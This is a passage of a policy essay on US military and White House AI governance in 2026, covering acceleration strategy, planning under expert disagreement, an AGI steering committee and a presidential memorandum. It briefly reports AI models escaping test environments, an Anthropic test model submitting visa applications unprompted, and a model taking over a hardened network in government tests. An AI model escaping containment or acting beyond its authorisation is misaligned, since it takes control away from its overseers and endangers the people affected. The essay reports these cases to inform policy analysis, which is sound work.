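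Hegseth's claim is therefore convincing for drafting contracts, and fairly convincing for finding flaws in the department's own software, where delay gives attackers more time to exploit them. It is weak for software that selects targets, except perhaps in a war where slower targeting is already getting people killed. He could have asked each programme to estimate how much harm a month's delay would do and how much its worst likely mistake would do. Some programmes would then have gone faster, and others would have waited for tests.

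### Acting while the experts still disagree

#### Steps worth taking on every view

Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon was well aware of AI and did not need a wake-up call. He said it needed "to get out of bed", meaning that it should act on what it already knew.

Most of what Danzig recommends would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or never. He wants deep AI expertise at senior levels, a working knowledge of AI among other officers, and closer relations with AI companies. An official who thinks AGI is hype needs people with this knowledge to avoid buying bad software, and one who expects AGI soon needs them to recognise it when it arrives. Danzig suggests developing this expertise through promotions. Civilian leaders choose whom to recommend for three- and four-star rank, so they can promote officers who understand AI, and ambitious junior officers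 will notice. He thinks Congress can help or hinder these efforts but can't direct them.

He warns against using a future weapon as an excuse for neglect today. He recalls that after nuclear weapons arrived, some people thought strong conventional forces were no longer necessary, then found they still needed them for lesser conflicts.

The main objection is that steps acceptable to everyone may be too small. If the officials who fear loss of control are right, the Pentagon could have well-informed admirals and still have no way to stop a rogue system. Danzig's complaint that the department is awake and in bed also leaves open what it should do once it starts to act. Hegseth's strategy was the department's third for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). That fits Danzig's complaint, but Hegseth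 could fairly answer that he was trying to get the department to act.

#### Plans judged by their worst plausible outcome

Officials who cannot agree on probabilities can choose the plan with the least bad worst case. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, gave Japan as an example of what can happen to a military that doesn't. In the late 1930s, Japan trained a tiny number of superb pilots and gave them fast planes that could not take much damage. This worked well until Japan was in a long industrial war, when it would have been better off with sturdier planes and a larger number of merely good pilots.

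Suppose a navy is designing a ship and expects AI to do much of the maintenance. It can plan for a small crew, or pay for a full crew that could keep the ship going without AI. The lifetime costs, in millions of pounds, might be:

| Plan | If the AI works | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small crew | 50 | 400 |
| Full crew | 100 | 100 |

The small crew could cost £400 million, while the full crew never costs more than £100 million. A navy that judges plans by their worst outcome will therefore choose the full crew, without needing to know how likely the AI is to fail.

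However, this can be a very expensive way to avoid an argument. On average, the small crew is cheaper unless the chance of failure exceeds 50/350, or about 14%. If the real chance is 1%, the small crew costs £53.5 million on average, and the navy's caution costs an extra £46.5 million per ship. Deciding what is "plausible" also involves judging probability. Somebody has to decide whether a rogue AI seizing the fleet is plausible enough to plan for, and that may be what the experts were arguing about.

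#### Triggers agreed in advance

People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on what they would do if a particular thing happened. In April 2026, for example, a defence minister and her sceptical deputy could have signed a rule about software contractors, who often have remote access to a ministry's networks. If government testers saw a model take over a hardened network without human help, the ministry would cut that access within 72 hours and restore it one contractor at a time. The deputy could have signed because he expected the condition never to be met. AISI's Zero Energy result would have triggered the rule in December, without a new debate about whether AI was overhyped.

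There might instead have been a debate about whether the condition had been met. The deputy could have argued that it had not, because nobody was defending the simulated network. Anyone who dislikes the result can dispute a trigger in this way. A good trigger would specify in advance whether the network needs defenders, which tests count and who decides.

The more serious objection is that the trigger may come too late. In April, it was uncertain whether AI could succeed against hardened networks, but by the end of the year it could reliably succeed against one. A measure that takes 18 months to put in place would need a trigger based on a much earlier and weaker sign, which would produce more false alarms. And a trigger based on domestic tests would not detect a dangerous model that a rival keeps secret.

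### The steering committee Congress ordered

The United States now has several bodies that are supposed to turn beliefs about AI into policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act passed that December, required the defence secretary to set up one of them by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the department's chief AI officer.

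Congress gave them a demanding list of tasks:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI.
- Analyse forecasts of the technologies that might lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips that imitate the brain.
- Assess where adversaries are heading, including any pursuit of AGI.
- Work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, and how humans could override it.
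- Develop ways to defend against an adversary's advanced AI.

The U.S. Congress assumed that AGI was plausible enough to plan for, without taking a position on when or whether it will arrive. An earlier bill would have called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The milder final name may have made the committee easier for sceptics to support, but its duties still included AGI.

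The members have the power to move money and people, which many advisory boards lack. But they are very busy, and few are likely to be able to judge an AGI forecast themselves. Congress did not require the committee to include outside AI researchers, although the secretary may add representatives of innovation centres. The committee is only required to meet once every three months. A body that met on 1 April and 1 July would have had one meeting between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped.

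By early December 2026, there was no clear public evidence that the committee had met or even existed. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, before most officials surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology expected AGI to arrive.

### The June memorandum and the rules for autonomous weapons

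President Trump's memorandum of 5 June bases national security policy on four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to military and intelligence work, and accountability keeps commanders responsible for its lawful use.

Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and Trump defined each term. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, "under given conditions". A robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its makers did not intend. People can monitor and correct a controllable system, and can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable one towards chosen objectives. Steerability in this sense is close to what AI researchers call alignment. So in June the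 president demanded steerability, which Hegseth had been willing in January to accept in imperfect form.

The two documents can be reconciled because Trump did not say how steerable a system has to be. He gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. "Without delay" will mean after the tests if those methods are strict, but weak methods will provide little assurance.

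Observers drew opposite conclusions about the memorandum. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that it bans unlawful surveillance, whereas Trump's 2025 policies had no such restrictions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that it only pays lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum could be stricter than Trump's 2025 policies and still be looser than the Biden memorandum it replaced.

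Trump seems to have assumed that frontier models are already useful enough to deploy widely, and that testing can make them safe enough. He never mentioned AGI, but he told agencies to review their AI policies every year, which suggests he expected capabilities to change quickly. He also treated officials' lack of knowledge as part of the problem, and ordered a training curriculum on what frontier AI can and cannot do and a reserve of outside experts for the government to call on. Danzig has asked for much the same measures.

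Hegseth had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. As of early December, there was no clear public sign that he had. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. Otherwise the most consequential decisions could fall outside the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the directive's structure but tightening its terms, because people use labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

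Meanwhile, the department is pressing ahead with the weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Cheap drones need not be very autonomous, so the command does not depend on strong claims about what AI can do, but its commander will need to know what the new rules allow.

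### The intelligence chief takes over AI policy

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a role that extends to domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton had run the intelligence agencies for only two months. He is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026).

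On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he later called the task force the Super Intelligence Force. Official statements are now harder to interpret because "super intelligence" can refer to a chatbot or to an artificial superintelligence.

Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no budget or legal authority. It grew out of a one-page accord without penalties that AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in September. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to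 regulate itself.

The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cyber threats, including those to critical infrastructure; biological threats and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The last of these suggests that the White House now takes loss of control seriously enough to study it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

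Michael is to build a system through which companies report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such reports would give officials evidence they have mostly lacked of what models do outside planned tests. The plan depends on companies noticing when a model misbehaves and promptly telling the government. Their incentives to do so are mixed, because Ferguson's commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and a company may worry that an honest report will become evidence against it.

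Clayton is well placed to combine evidence that is usually kept separate: intelligence on Chinese models, classified tests of American ones and, if Michael's system works, the companies' own incident reports. But he now has an AI policy to defend, which is a risk because intelligence chiefs are supposed to tell presidents things that may embarrass the administration. An analyst who concludes that voluntary cooperation is failing would be criticising her own director's project. The next *Annual Threat Assessment*, if it appears in March as the last one did, will be an early chance to see whether the agencies put probabilities on their claims about AI.

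The task force and the Pentagon's steering committee should both reach conclusions within two weeks of each other in early 2027. Michael helps lead one and has a seat by law on the other, and he receives the monthly progress reports on Hegseth's drive for speed. If the two bodies agree, Congress should ask how much of their evidence came through his office.
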